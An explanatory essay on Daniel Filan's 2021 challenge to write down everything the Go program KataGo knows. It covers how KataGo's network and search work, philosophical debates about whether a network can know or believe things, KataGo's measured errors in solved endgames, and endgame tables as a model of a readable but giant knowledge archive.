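# Can everything a superhuman game-playing network knows be written down, and at what cost?

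## The 2021 challenge and how a Go program works

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged his colleagues to "know everything that the best go bot knows about go." Go is a two-player board game whose strongest players are now computer programs. These programs are built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. They pick excellent moves and attach percentages to them, but their output contains no reasons in words. Filan meant propositional knowledge, which can be expressed in statements that are true or false, such as "this group is dead".

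His motive was AI safety rather than Go. According to several views in his field, nobody can safely build human-level AI out of neural networks without understanding the computation inside them, and he wrote that "we basically do not" understand the most advanced networks. He thought it would be hard to work out in the abstract what understanding is, so he proposed a concrete object to practise on.

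Filan's challenge required knowing literally everything a Go program knows about Go. The program had to be the best currently available, or have a rating statistically hard to tell apart from the best. Filan allowed a "silver medal" for understanding any program that was the best at some time after his post. He also let challengers build their own, more understandable program, provided it was the best.

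A challenger who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to a novel strategy without running it. Filan's example was mimic Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. The challenger could also write a new program that played just like the original, "without copying over all the numbers". This condition rules out copying the network's weights (its trained constants), which would reproduce the play perfectly without explaining it.

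Go suited the purpose for several reasons. Most attempts to look inside neural networks had studied image recognition networks, and Filan wanted a case that involved planning. Go already had some theory, including the board's symmetries and optimal play in the late endgame. The challenge also had a built-in deadline, because the best program keeps changing.

He named KataGo as the best program open to the public. According to the KataGo project, a training run that ended in June 2020 had made it much stronger than its competitors, including the strongest official networks of Leela Zero, another open-source program. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) still ranked it as the strongest open-source program based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program.

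### The objection

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that Filan had stretched the word "know" until it was no longer well defined, and asked him to restate the challenge without it. On some readings, Ngo wrote, the goal looked wildly unmanageable, like trying to convert everything in a trained athlete's instincts into a set of propositions. He thought someone should explain why the goal was realistic before people started working on it.

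Filan said it was not obvious that the target was realistic, and he would be surprised if reaching it took fewer than 10 person-years. He still held that the extracted knowledge should cover the athlete's instincts too, though the propositions could be as modest as "it's a good idea to do x in case y".

This sounded to Ngo like a request to revive GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), the older style of program whose knowledge people wrote by hand as rules and symbols. He said he was being unusually critical because several plans for making AI safe had come to depend on very optimistic assumptions about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He wanted the people who held those assumptions to defend them, and feared that otherwise people would simply adopt them from one another.

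Filan answered that a "massive heroic effort" would be necessary, that such efforts sometimes work, and that he had no private information suggesting that success was more likely than it first appeared. Shortly afterwards he added that his thoughts had not settled.

Neither man claimed to have shown whether the task could succeed. Ngo asked for an argument that it was feasible, and Filan did not have one. Filan offered the figure of 10 person-years, about 18,000 hours of work, as a minimum rather than an estimate, and gave no breakdown or upper limit.

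The athlete comparison gets some support from David Wu, who created KataGo and plays Go at dan level, the grades that strong amateurs hold. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says he writes code almost as he would write a proof, keeping track of every condition that has to hold, but plays Go mostly by snap pattern recognition, with some calculation and a lot of fuzzy judgement calls. So even a person who is very good at explicit rules does not seem to play by them. However, this is one person's account of how he plays, and it leaves open whether a patient observer could write his instincts down.

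### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once they are down. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, though rule sets differ on how to count it.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board.

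A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Groups usually live by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill either one first, because a stone played there would have no liberty while the group still had one in the other eye. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is seeing early which groups will live.

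Distant parts of the board can affect each other, and the ladder is the clearest example. One player chases a group that has a single liberty left. The defender extends the group by a stone and gains a second liberty, the attacker takes one away, and the two moves repeat in a diagonal staircase across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. If it first meets a stone of the defender's colour, the group usually escapes. A stone in the far corner can therefore decide the outcome long before the ladder reaches it.

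In some positions the two sides could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the ko rule forbids immediate recapture. The player who has just lost the stone must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat so large that the opponent answers it, and may then retake. Who wins the ko fight often depends on how many such threats each side has across the whole board.

### One move through KataGo

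Wu first released KataGo in 2019, building on the published design of AlphaZero. He told Go Magic that DeepMind had deliberately kept that design simple, which left many easy improvements for others to make. The AI researcher Eric Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, and that most players now train against it.

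Suppose KataGo is choosing Black's move in the middle of a game. The program first converts the position into a stack of 19 by 19 grids. Each grid represents one simple fact, such as where the black stones are, where the white stones are, or where ko forbids a move, with a 1 at each point where the fact is true and a 0 everywhere else. Ordinary code also works out a few facts of Go, such as how many liberties a group has and whether a ladder would capture it, and adds them as further grids. The network's input therefore includes a little hand-written Go knowledge.

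In the networks that KataGo used in 2021, the grids then passed through a long series of convolutional layers. Each layer takes in a stack of grids, or channels, and produces a new stack. The value of new channel *j* at point *p* is

*h′ⱼ(p) = f( bⱼ + Σᵢ Σ_d wᵢⱼ(d) · hᵢ(p + d) )*

Here *i* runs over the incoming channels and *d* over the nine positions of a 3 by 3 window centred on *p*. The *w* and *b* are trained constants, and *f* is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Every point receives a weighted sum of the values at and around it in the previous layer. The weights are the same all over the board, so the same arrangement of stones produces the same response in any corner. Early channels can respond only to small shapes, and later ones combine these into larger and subtler patterns. Training doesn't label the channels, so people have to discover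 afterwards whether any of them corresponds to an idea that a Go player would recognise.

Because the window is so small, each layer carries information only one point further, and opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, lists one with only six blocks. A block is a short bundle of layers that usually holds two convolutions, so six blocks carry information about a dozen points. According to the page, this network cannot take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak when a very large group is in danger or when two groups race to capture each other.

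Wu's remedy was global pooling. A pooling layer computes the average and maximum of some channels over the entire board and feeds the results back to every point, so each point receives a summary of the whole position in one step. Wu explained to Go Magic that local decisions often depend on such a summary. A player in a ko needs to know whether there are threats elsewhere, and a player who is behind should take more risks. Global pooling made the network much stronger, but the summary is coarse. An average can show that there are many weak white groups, but not where they are.

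The network produces two main outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to every legal move, including a pass, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. The value predicts who will win. KataGo also predicts the final score and which player will own each part of the board.

If the program stopped there, it could simply play the move with the highest policy. Instead it searches. It tries a promising move, applies the network to the position that results, tries a promising reply, and keeps extending the lines of play that look worthwhile. The rule for choosing which move to try next, in the AlphaZero form that KataGo elaborates, is to take the move *a* with the largest

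*Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))*

where *Q(a)* is the average value found so far after move *a*, *P(a)* is its policy, *n(a)* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected.

Suppose, for example, that the search has made 16 tries and *c* is 1. Move A has a policy of 0.60, 12 tries and an average value of 0.48, which gives 0.48 + 0.60 × 4/13, or about 0.66. Move B has a policy of 0.25, 4 tries and an average value of 0.55, which gives 0.55 + 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.75. The search therefore tries B next, even though A has a much higher policy. If B's average stays higher as the search continues, B will get most of the tries, and the program normally plays the move with the most tries. Since March 2022, KataGo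 has run this search on a graph instead of a tree, so different orders of the same moves share their results when they lead to the same position.

Search accounts for a large part of the program's strength. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a site that documents attacks on KataGo, reports that one of its 40-block networks plays without search at about the level of a top-100 European player, which is very good but well short of superhuman. By KataGo's own rule of thumb, each doubling of speed, which allows twice as much search in the same time, may be worth 150 to 250 points on the Elo rating scale. A gap of that size predicts that the stronger side will take roughly 70 to 80 percent of the points in play. A complete account of the network would therefore leave out part of what makes the program play as it does, because the program also performs new calculations on every move, which a complete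 account of the program would have to cover.

Training blurs the line between the network and the search, because it turns the results of search into weights. KataGo plays against itself using search, and its network then learns to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search preferred. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for the network to learn from. Jang and Patel touch on how mysterious it is that about ten layers of arithmetic can stand in for a simulation that runs very deep into the tree of possible games. Wu points out that the value, the network's forecast of the winner, improves more slowly and with more noise than the policy, because a game yields a great deal of information about which moves worked but only one final result.

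### The size of the network, and its successors

The public training run began in November 2020. By the autumn of 2026, some 1,500 volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games, and the run had produced 958 successive networks. The strongest network with a confident rating was kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M. The "b11c768" means that it has 11 blocks with 768 channels each. The "tf" evidently stands for transformer, a design which, unlike a convolution, lets each point draw directly on any other point, however far away.

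These names give a rough count of the weights. A 40-block network with 256 channels, the kind in use around the time of the challenge, has about 47 million weights in its convolutions (40 × 2 × 9 × 256²) if every block has two convolutions. A textbook transformer block of width 768 has about 12 × 768² weights, so 11 of them would have about 78 million. KataGo's blocks may differ from the textbook design, so the second figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

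Filan's deadline has been a real constraint. KataGo switched its self-play to a 60-block network in January 2022, introduced a new block design in March 2023, and moved to a larger 28-block version in May 2024. A still larger 40-block network followed in April 2026, and the first transformers were added to the run that August. In September the developers reported that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, and that they were working on a fix. A team that had spent those years analyzing a 2021-style network could win the silver medal at most. Some of its findings about Go might apply to the newer networks, but its findings about particular layers and channels would not.

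How much of Filan's challenge anyone could meet depends on three questions. The first is what it means for a network to know something, when no step in the calculation above has the form of a statement. The second is whether "everything" includes the exact probabilities or only their gist, and whether it includes what the search works out during play. The third is how much work the task would take, for which the original exchange gives only Filan's minimum of 10 person-years.

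## What it means for a Go network to know something

Ngo objected to Filan's use of the word "know", but he wrote that a trained AlphaZero network knows lots of things about Go, in much the way that a dog knows lots of things about running. He and Filan disagreed about simpler programs. Other readers of Filan's post doubted that "know" applied to any network.

### Three definitions and four test cases

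Ngo's working definition of knowing a fact is having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and yields the fact fairly easily.

Filan corrected "propositional knowledge" to propositional belief, which can be false. He treated belief as a property of the computation actually running, rather than of the algorithm as a whole. He considered it part of the challenge to say more precisely what it means for a network to believe something.

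Some commenters held that a network has only a process, so "know" means something different for a machine than for a person. One of them compared knowing how to add with knowing how to use a calculator. Someone who can add has most of what it takes to build a simple adding machine, unlike someone who can only press the buttons. A program that lost a game in training may keep nothing of that game except a slightly different weight. On this view, a researcher who worked out how the network operates would know something that the network does not. Another commenter accepted that both networks and people can know things, but said it doesn't follow that a person can know what a network knows.

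Quicksort is a standard procedure for putting a list in order. It picks one item, moves smaller items in front of it and larger items behind, and repeats this on each part. Ngo would not say that quicksort knows how to sort, because "quicksort sorts lists" conveys more and doesn't suggest a mind. The process view leads to the same conclusion. Filan did not discuss quicksort, but little in it fits his definition. Halfway through a run, the computer's memory records that some numbers are smaller than others, but nothing in it looks like a belief about sorting.

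The program that trains a Go network is harder to classify. Filan said that it knows the rules, because it contains a simulator that applies them and decides who has won. He added that anyone could fairly easily extract the rules from the simulator, which seems to meet Ngo's own definition. Ngo answered that the simulator was too simple to count as a mental model. He wanted some flexibility and generality, since otherwise rocks would know the laws of physics. He said that the programmers know the rules of Go, but the training procedure knows them no more than evolution knows what dying is. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on an amount of flexibility that nobody has specified. It also implies that KataGo's hand-written code for working out ladders knows nothing about them, while the network that receives the code's results might.

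A good shape raises a different problem, because its exact worth depends on the rest of the board. When a player captures a single stone, the four capturing stones often form a diamond around the empty point, which Go players call a ponnuki and consider strong. A trained network might well contain activity that means roughly "White has a ponnuki here, and no nearby black group cancels its influence". To understand this rough version, a person needs only the idea that a ponnuki is valuable and a sense of what makes it less so. Getting the exact worth may be impossible without more or less repeating the network's own calculation. Ngo's definition then gives different answers depending on who extracts the figure, since the network produces it in a single pass but a person can't get it easily. Filan's definition allows a belief that this ponnuki is worth a great deal here, but it does not settle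 whether the last decimal place is part of that belief. A commenter suggested treating a detail as mere implementation if equally strong networks differ on it, though he thought the test was too simple in that form.

The last case is an imaginary program that would train an AlphaZero-like network for a million years before making its first move. When switched on, the program knows less about Go than an ordinary player, but by the time it plays it will know far more. Filan said at one point that it knows whatever the trained network would know. Ngo objected that the laws of physics gave rise to people and still know nothing. Filan's better answer was that such a program knows different things at different times. The challenger would then have to find out what the program always knows, and have a quick way to find out what it knows at any given moment.

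KataGo's weights stay fixed throughout a game, so whatever one pass through the network produces is available in every position from the start. Search adds results that hold for one position, such as finding that a tempting capture fails eight moves later. It makes sense to say that the network knows what a single pass produces, and that the network and search together find out the rest.

The process view is the least convincing of the three if it means that networks know nothing. A brain is a process too, and a person's memory of a lost game is presumably some change in the connections between neurons, yet we still say the person remembers the game. The view is right to warn, however, that the everyday word "know" is imprecise, so the only complete answer to exactly what a network knows may be a copy of the network.

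### Knowing how and knowing that

Ngo's comparison with the athlete belongs to an older dispute in philosophy. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person is guided by a proposition considered beforehand. In his chess example, a clever player teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of, and the opponent memorises them all. The opponent may still play stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

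Another maxim about how to apply maxims wouldn't help a player who applies them badly, since he would have to apply that one as well. Ryle made this into a regress argument. People can consider a proposition well or badly, so if every intelligent act first required considering a proposition intelligently, no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle also rejected the reply that a skilful player knows the maxims "implicitly". He thought this reply relied on the assumption that skill must come down to knowing truths, and still couldn't explain how someone might accept all those truths and play stupidly.

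Ryle's argument seems to favour Ngo, but Ryle also thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Logicians had done this for reasoning by extracting general formulas from inferences people already made. His argument is therefore compatible with a complete written account of the athlete's instincts, and implies only that reading it would not make anyone an athlete.

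A computer program avoids the regress because the machine carries out an instruction without needing another instruction on how to do so. But to use one of Filan's modest propositions, the program has to be able to tell when "case y" has arisen. The program cannot use "Defend a weak group before you attack" until someone has also written down how to recognise a weak group from the stones. Much of an athlete's or a Go player's skill may consist of this kind of recognition.

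We also can't learn from Ryle's argument what is inside a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that he used "knowing-that" to mean consulting recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions. It adds that a debate begs the question against him if it simply assumes inner states that represent propositions. According to the survey chapter *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, he started from the family of words such as "clever", "sensible" and "careful". On his account, we can call a Go program's move clever because of how the program plays, without deciding whether anything inside it represents a proposition.

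Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that a woman knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and thinks of it in the practical manner that goes with doing it. If they are right, the athlete's instincts consist of propositional knowledge. This is only limited help to Filan, who needs written sentences that can be understood without a demonstration. The athlete may be able to express the proposition only by saying "this is how" while demonstrating.

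Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit, and held that we know more than we can tell. An essay in VoegelinView gives the examples of people who speak English without being able to state its grammar, or who swim without being able to explain the technique. Polanyi's own example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) was cycling. To stay upright at a given angle of lean, a cyclist must steer a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and nobody learns to ride by reading it. But an outsider wrote it down, so the athlete's inability to state his instincts is weak evidence that nobody else could. Polanyi's formula covers only one part of riding a bicycle, however, and doesn't show how many such rules a whole sport would take.

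After AlphaGo's successes, REINS, a research project on responsible AI, published a short blog post called *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* The post overstates both how implicit the program's knowledge is and how explicit human Go knowledge is. It calls the program's knowledge "entirely implicit", says that people can get at it only by playing against the machine, and describes human knowledge as largely explicit. David Wu's reliance on snap recognition suggests that strong human players leave much of what they know unsaid, without meaning to. And researchers can read every weight and intermediate result in a Go network, which nobody can do with an athlete's brain.

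### Many facts in one set of weights

Reading every number in a network does not help much if no group of numbers corresponds to a fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used this possibility in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* to argue that if human memory worked like a certain kind of neural network, beliefs would not exist.

Ramsey and his co-authors begin by claiming that people ordinarily treat beliefs as separate items that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may have two grounds for thinking that the butler is lying: the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed for the season, and the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. People also assume that there is a fact about which ground Clouseau used.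 He might have known for months that the hotel was closed but not thought of it when he concluded that the butler was lying. Ramsey and his co-authors call these assumptions propositional modularity.

The next premise is that a neural network can store many facts without keeping each one in a separate part. Older models of memory gave each proposition its own node, so a psychologist could delete one and leave the rest alone. The standard illustration of the difference is a small network that learns to judge sixteen simple statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Every weight helps with many of the statements. A similar network trained on the same statements plus one more has different weights throughout, so comparing the two networks reveals no part that corresponds to the added fact. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask which stored statement the network used to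 answer a particular question.

The final premise concerns what to do when a new theory contains nothing like the things in an old one. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, and nobody concluded that the planets didn't exist. Chemists and physicists did conclude that phlogiston and caloric fluid didn't exist, because nothing in the new theories resembled them closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues argue that if memory works like their networks, beliefs don't exist either. They admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case, so the decision is a judgement call. They also stress that their conclusion is conditional, so someone who is certain that beliefs exist can infer instead that human memory does not work like these networks. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich restated the claim to say that certain network models are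 incompatible with the common-sense conception of belief.

The conditional matters less for a Go network, because we already know that it is a neural network. If the storage premise holds for it, no separate place in KataGo stores the value of a ponnuki, and nobody can list everything the network knows by going through its weights piece by piece.

The argument from storage still doesn't show that the inventory is impossible. The formula *y* = 2*x* + 1 contains two constants, and it gives *y* for every *x*, such as 7 when *x* is 3 and 9 when *x* is 4. None of these facts has its own part of the formula, yet all of them are easy to extract. Extraction depends on whether the whole has a short description, and the argument from storage doesn't establish whether it does.

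Other replies dispute the first premise. Perhaps common sense makes no claims about internal organisation. When we say that Henry forgot where the keys were, we may be describing only what he will now say and do, so no discovery about how memories are stored could prove us wrong. If so, a report of a belief could be correct without there being any particular part to look for. Another reply looks for beliefs in the network's momentary activity rather than in its weights, since separate patterns of activity might stand for separate propositions. But activity ends with the calculation, while Henry believes things about his keys even when he is asleep.

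In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that a system can have beliefs without an architecture built around them, and that those beliefs can still explain what it does. He also discusses, for another purpose, an experiment that bears on the storage premise. Meng and colleagues (2022) located the middle layer of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Adjusting that layer can make such a model answer "Rome", and the altered model will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is close to changing one belief and leaving the others in place, but the change is fragile. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model does not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Storage in that model seems to be less tidy than Henry's memory but less thoroughly mixed than the small network's. Because it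 is a language model, the result is only indirect evidence about Go.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are relations to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 0.25. He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system takes in the computational facts about an AI, plus relevant facts about its surroundings, and outputs a running list of its attitudes.

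Chalmers's example comes from chess. The log records the goal of winning the game, then the judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A fuller log would link each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it, which he calls reason logging, or to the internal mechanism responsible for it.

KataGo's value output already provides one line of such a log, the probability that one side will win. Someone would have to extract the lines above it, about which groups are weak and which moves threaten them.

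He uses "attitude" in a generalised sense that does not require a mind or belief in the full human sense. He is willing to count a thermostat as having an attitude because it represents the temperature and has a target. The content of an attitude also need not take the form of a sentence. An animal's internal map, for example, can be right or wrong about a place. This broader definition is useful for Go, where much of what a network represents may resemble a map of influence across the board more than a list of statements. It also avoids most of the objection that networks have only a process, but it relies on a weaker notion of belief.

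Chalmers separates attitudes that are active at a given time from standing attitudes, which are inactive but could become active. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations (the intermediate results for the current input) would encode the active attitudes, and the weights would encode the standing ones. A thought log of a single game would record only active attitudes. If no ladder came up during the game, the log would contain nothing about ladders, even if the network handled them well.

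Filan's challenge is about standing attitudes, of which there may be infinitely many. Anyone who believes that a group is dead arguably also believes that the group is dead or the moon is made of cheese, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, logging only the most significant ones, or answering queries about attitudes that meet some criterion. Logging only active attitudes abandons the inventory of standing ones. The other two methods can contribute to that inventory, but someone has to decide which attitudes are significant or which queries to ask. Running the log over a great many games would help, but it would sample only a tiny fraction of the positions that could reveal the network's standing knowledge.

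Philosophers also lack a complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. In information-based theories, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. In use-based theories, it represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. According to Chalmers, the information-based approach works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, while the use-based approach often leaves several interpretations open. Suppose a channel in a Go network becomes active when a group has few liberties. It might represent "few liberties", "in danger" or "worth attacking", which usually occur together. A researcher could try to separate them by changing the channel's activity and observing how the network's choice of moves changes.

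Chalmers finds practical obstacles in each of the current methods:

- Causal tracing, the method behind the Eiffel Tower experiment, handles one prespecified fact at a time.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, and they have used probes to look for chess concepts. Each proposition normally needs its own probe, and the researchers must already know in which training examples the proposition is true.
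- Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express the activity as a few active features out of a very large set. They can turn up features that nobody thought to look for. In the study he discusses, the largest had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. But they mostly find concepts, and "group" and "dead" do not yet make "this group is dead". He thinks it out of the question that every proposition will have a feature of its own.

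Chalmers also considers the written reasoning that some language models produce, which often misreports what happened inside the model. A Go network produces no such reasoning. Some contents may not be expressible in any existing language, and the log would need new notation for them. Chalmers expects the whole programme to take decades, but argues that it is worth pursuing because partial logs would be useful. He doesn't claim that a complete log is within reach.

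The requirement that researchers already know what is true can be hard to meet in Go. They can easily check whether there is a black stone on a certain point, but they can't check who is winning in most middle-game positions, because no one has solved Go on the full board. The exceptions are specially constructed endgames.

### When the program is wrong

Husna and Müller used such endgames to compare KataGo with perfect play. They took 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's mathematical book on Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. They also used a modified version of each problem that keeps the same local values but separates the contested areas with safe stones. An exact solver can then treat each area as a small separate game, work out its value, and combine the results to find a provably best move.

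They then had the solver play out some of the problems and collected 126 test positions, which they called perfect games. Another 371 positions came from simplified versions of a single problem. They tested a strong KataGo network with 18 blocks and a much weaker one with 6 blocks on each position, both alone and with a short search of 100 visits (a visit is one try in the search). They counted a move as correct if it kept the win, and averaged the results of five runs.

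| Test set | Positions | Strong network alone | Strong network, 100 visits | Weak network alone | Weak network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 95.8% | 97.4% |

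The gap between the strong network's two columns directly measures how much search adds to the network's immediate output. The gap is about 15 percentage points on the 22 original problems. The two larger sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two.

KataGo also played matches against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8 percent of the perfect games and in every match from the simplified set. The 90.8 percent measures the network and search together, in artificial positions that the program should have won, so it doesn't estimate how much KataGo knows about Go in general.

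In a subset of positions, the solver could identify a winning move that was also the best locally. On the simplified set, the strong network alone chose a winning move every time but the locally best one only 72.8 percent of the time. Husna and Müller conclude that the network hasn't learned the correct relative values of moves in long corridors of territory, and that it often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. An inventory of the network's beliefs might therefore include a false entry such as "this capture is worth more than that corridor move".

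Search does not always correct such errors. In the original problem labeled C.3, only one move wins. Different searches recommended three different moves, all losing, and the estimated chance of winning stayed below 0.4 for every move even after more than 200,000 visits. In a modified version of another problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search went deeper. Its estimated chance of winning there was high for both winning and losing moves.

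Chalmers's rule of thumb is that if an AI system consistently gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief, and if its answer keeps changing, it probably has no settled belief. By this standard, KataGo has something like a false belief that White is losing in C.3, and no settled belief about which move is best. The word "false" is a little crude because the program outputs probabilities, and a figure below 0.4 for a move that certainly wins shows far too little confidence rather than a flat error.

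Filan's shift from knowledge to belief therefore makes the task larger. A list of what KataGo *knows* could leave out its view of C.3, since nobody can know something false. But Filan also wanted a new program that plays just like the original, so the list must include KataGo's errors. The new program would have to lose C.3 and share KataGo's weakness with large encircled groups. Outside positions that a solver can handle, the people compiling the list would often be unable to tell which entries were wrong. If KataGo rated a move much higher than professional players do, they could record the disagreement but would have no solver to settle it.

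## What would count as extracting everything

Filan wanted a statement of the program's beliefs, including the mistaken ones, but he did not specify its form. It could be held in one person's memory, or it could be a new program, an archive that nobody reads in full, or a machine that answers questions. The people who commented on his post in 2021 had different forms in mind, which partly explains why they disagreed about whether the task was possible.

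### Four targets

The strictest target is for one person to know everything the program knows and be able to use it in play. A commenter called gjm thought this approximately impossible. Another, Nisan, did not believe he could know everything a good Go program knows all at once, because "that's too much knowledge". Filan was more hopeful and bet that a Go professional could do it. Nisan then wondered whether someone could compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. His reasons for optimism were that the course could leave out whatever isn't really knowledge and could use concepts that professionals already have.

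One commenter proposed testing personal mastery by asking the challenger to predict the program's move in randomly generated positions without a computer's help. He noted that this is harder than playing at a superhuman level, since the challenger has to match the program's choices as well as its strength. He compared it to copying Michael Jordan's every move rather than matching his statistics. Filan replied that a successful challenger should be able to pass, but possibly with the help of a program they had written.

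The next target is a hand-written program that plays as well as the original, made without training or copying the weights. This was one of Filan's conditions for success. A commenter objected that if Filan wrote a better Go program than the best one, his would become the best, and he would face the same problem again with his own program. But he would at least have written every line of it himself, which isn't true of a trained network.

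Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a looser target, an object that captures everything the network knows and is "locally human-legible but potentially giant." Nobody has to read all of it, but readers must be able to understand any part they turn to.

The loosest target is on-demand extraction. Nisan imagined a question-answering system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, and Christiano accepted a question-answerer as a "lazy" version of the goal. gjm would accept a procedure that nearly always gives an understandable explanation of a given decision, provided explanations of different decisions fit into a reasonably consistent framework, and he thought this was not necessarily impossible. Filan said he basically agreed with gjm's whole comment, so by the end of the exchange he accepted that the strictest version was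 close to hopeless.

### An archive of true statements

A commenter called interstice thought that writing a program by hand to match the network was probably impossible. Much of what the network knows, he argued, might be a formula that predicts the winner by adding up 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Those coefficients need not have a shorter description, because they are just the numbers that predict best. He gave chess endgame tables as an even clearer example, and asked what it would mean to understand one fully, beyond understanding the procedure that builds it.

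An endgame table lists the result of every chess position with a given small set of pieces, assuming both sides play perfectly. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It generates all the positions and marks those in which Black is checkmated. Next it marks the positions in which White can give mate at once, then those in which Black cannot prevent this, and so on, one move further from mate each time. It does the same for Black's wins. Any position left unmarked is a draw.

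The tables grow very quickly as pieces are added. King and queen against king has at most 37,200 positions, since symmetry leaves ten distinct squares for the black king, with at most 60 for the white king and 62 for the queen. Each further piece multiplies the total by roughly 60. The seven-piece table covers about 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes in its most compact form. It was the first free table of its size, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can look up a position. A full eight-piece table would cover about 38 quadrillion positions, and nobody has finished one. Lichess's partial version, *Op1*, takes up about 69 terabytes (63 tebibytes). It contains only about 1.3 percent of eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings players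 reach.

Every entry is a clear proposition, such as "with White to move, this position is a win for White". A beginner can understand it, and the way it is constructed guarantees that it is true unless the program has a bug. It also avoids the previous section's difficulties, because nobody has to decide what an internal state represents or how many decimal places are part of the belief.

Still, having the table doesn't make anyone feel they understand these endgames. A person who read one entry per second would need about 13 million years to finish the seven-piece table. Some of its wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond what a human player could find. Someone can follow such a win by looking up each move, but the only reason they will find for a move is that the next position is also won.

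The table fails if the goal is for a person to master its contents, since nobody could memorise it. It succeeds completely if the goal is a giant object that people can read. If the goal is a system that people can query on demand, they can use the table to look up who wins and which moves keep the win, but not to get an explanation of a principle, which Nisan had asked for.

Surprisingly, people can produce the hand-written equal without understanding anything about the endgame except its rules. A programmer who knows only the rules of chess can write the short program that builds the table, which gives perfect play without any training or copied numbers. In theory, the same method works for Go, because a short program that tried every continuation to the end would play perfectly. But no computer could run it on a full board, and researchers have fully solved Go only on boards up to 5 by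 6. A sensible version of the target must therefore require the new program to use about as much computation as the old one.

Christiano told interstice that endgame tables are a fairly straightforward case for the lazy versions of the goal, since "position X is a win for white" is exactly the kind of statement the extracted knowledge would contain. He did not say that this would help anyone understand the endgame. Both seem right, because interstice was asking about playing strength and understanding, while Christiano was addressing whether the knowledge could be put in readable form.

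Christiano's answer also weakens the point about the 20,000 coefficients. Printed 50 to a page, they would fill a 400-page book, which is tiny compared with an endgame table. Each line would be readable if a person could understand the feature it referred to. For a Go network, this condition matters more than the length, because training doesn't label the features, and a coefficient for "channel 117" is no easier to understand than the weights.

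### KataGo's opening books

An endgame table records facts about chess, but Filan wanted the evaluations of a particular program. The KataGo project's opening books for small boards are closer to that. The first, for 7 by 7, dates from August 2021, the year of Filan's challenge. There are now books for 8 by 8 and 9 by 9, and for four smaller sizes from 6 by 5 to 8 by 5. A reader can browse from the empty board to any position in a book and see the moves KataGo considered, each with an estimated chance of winning and an estimated score.

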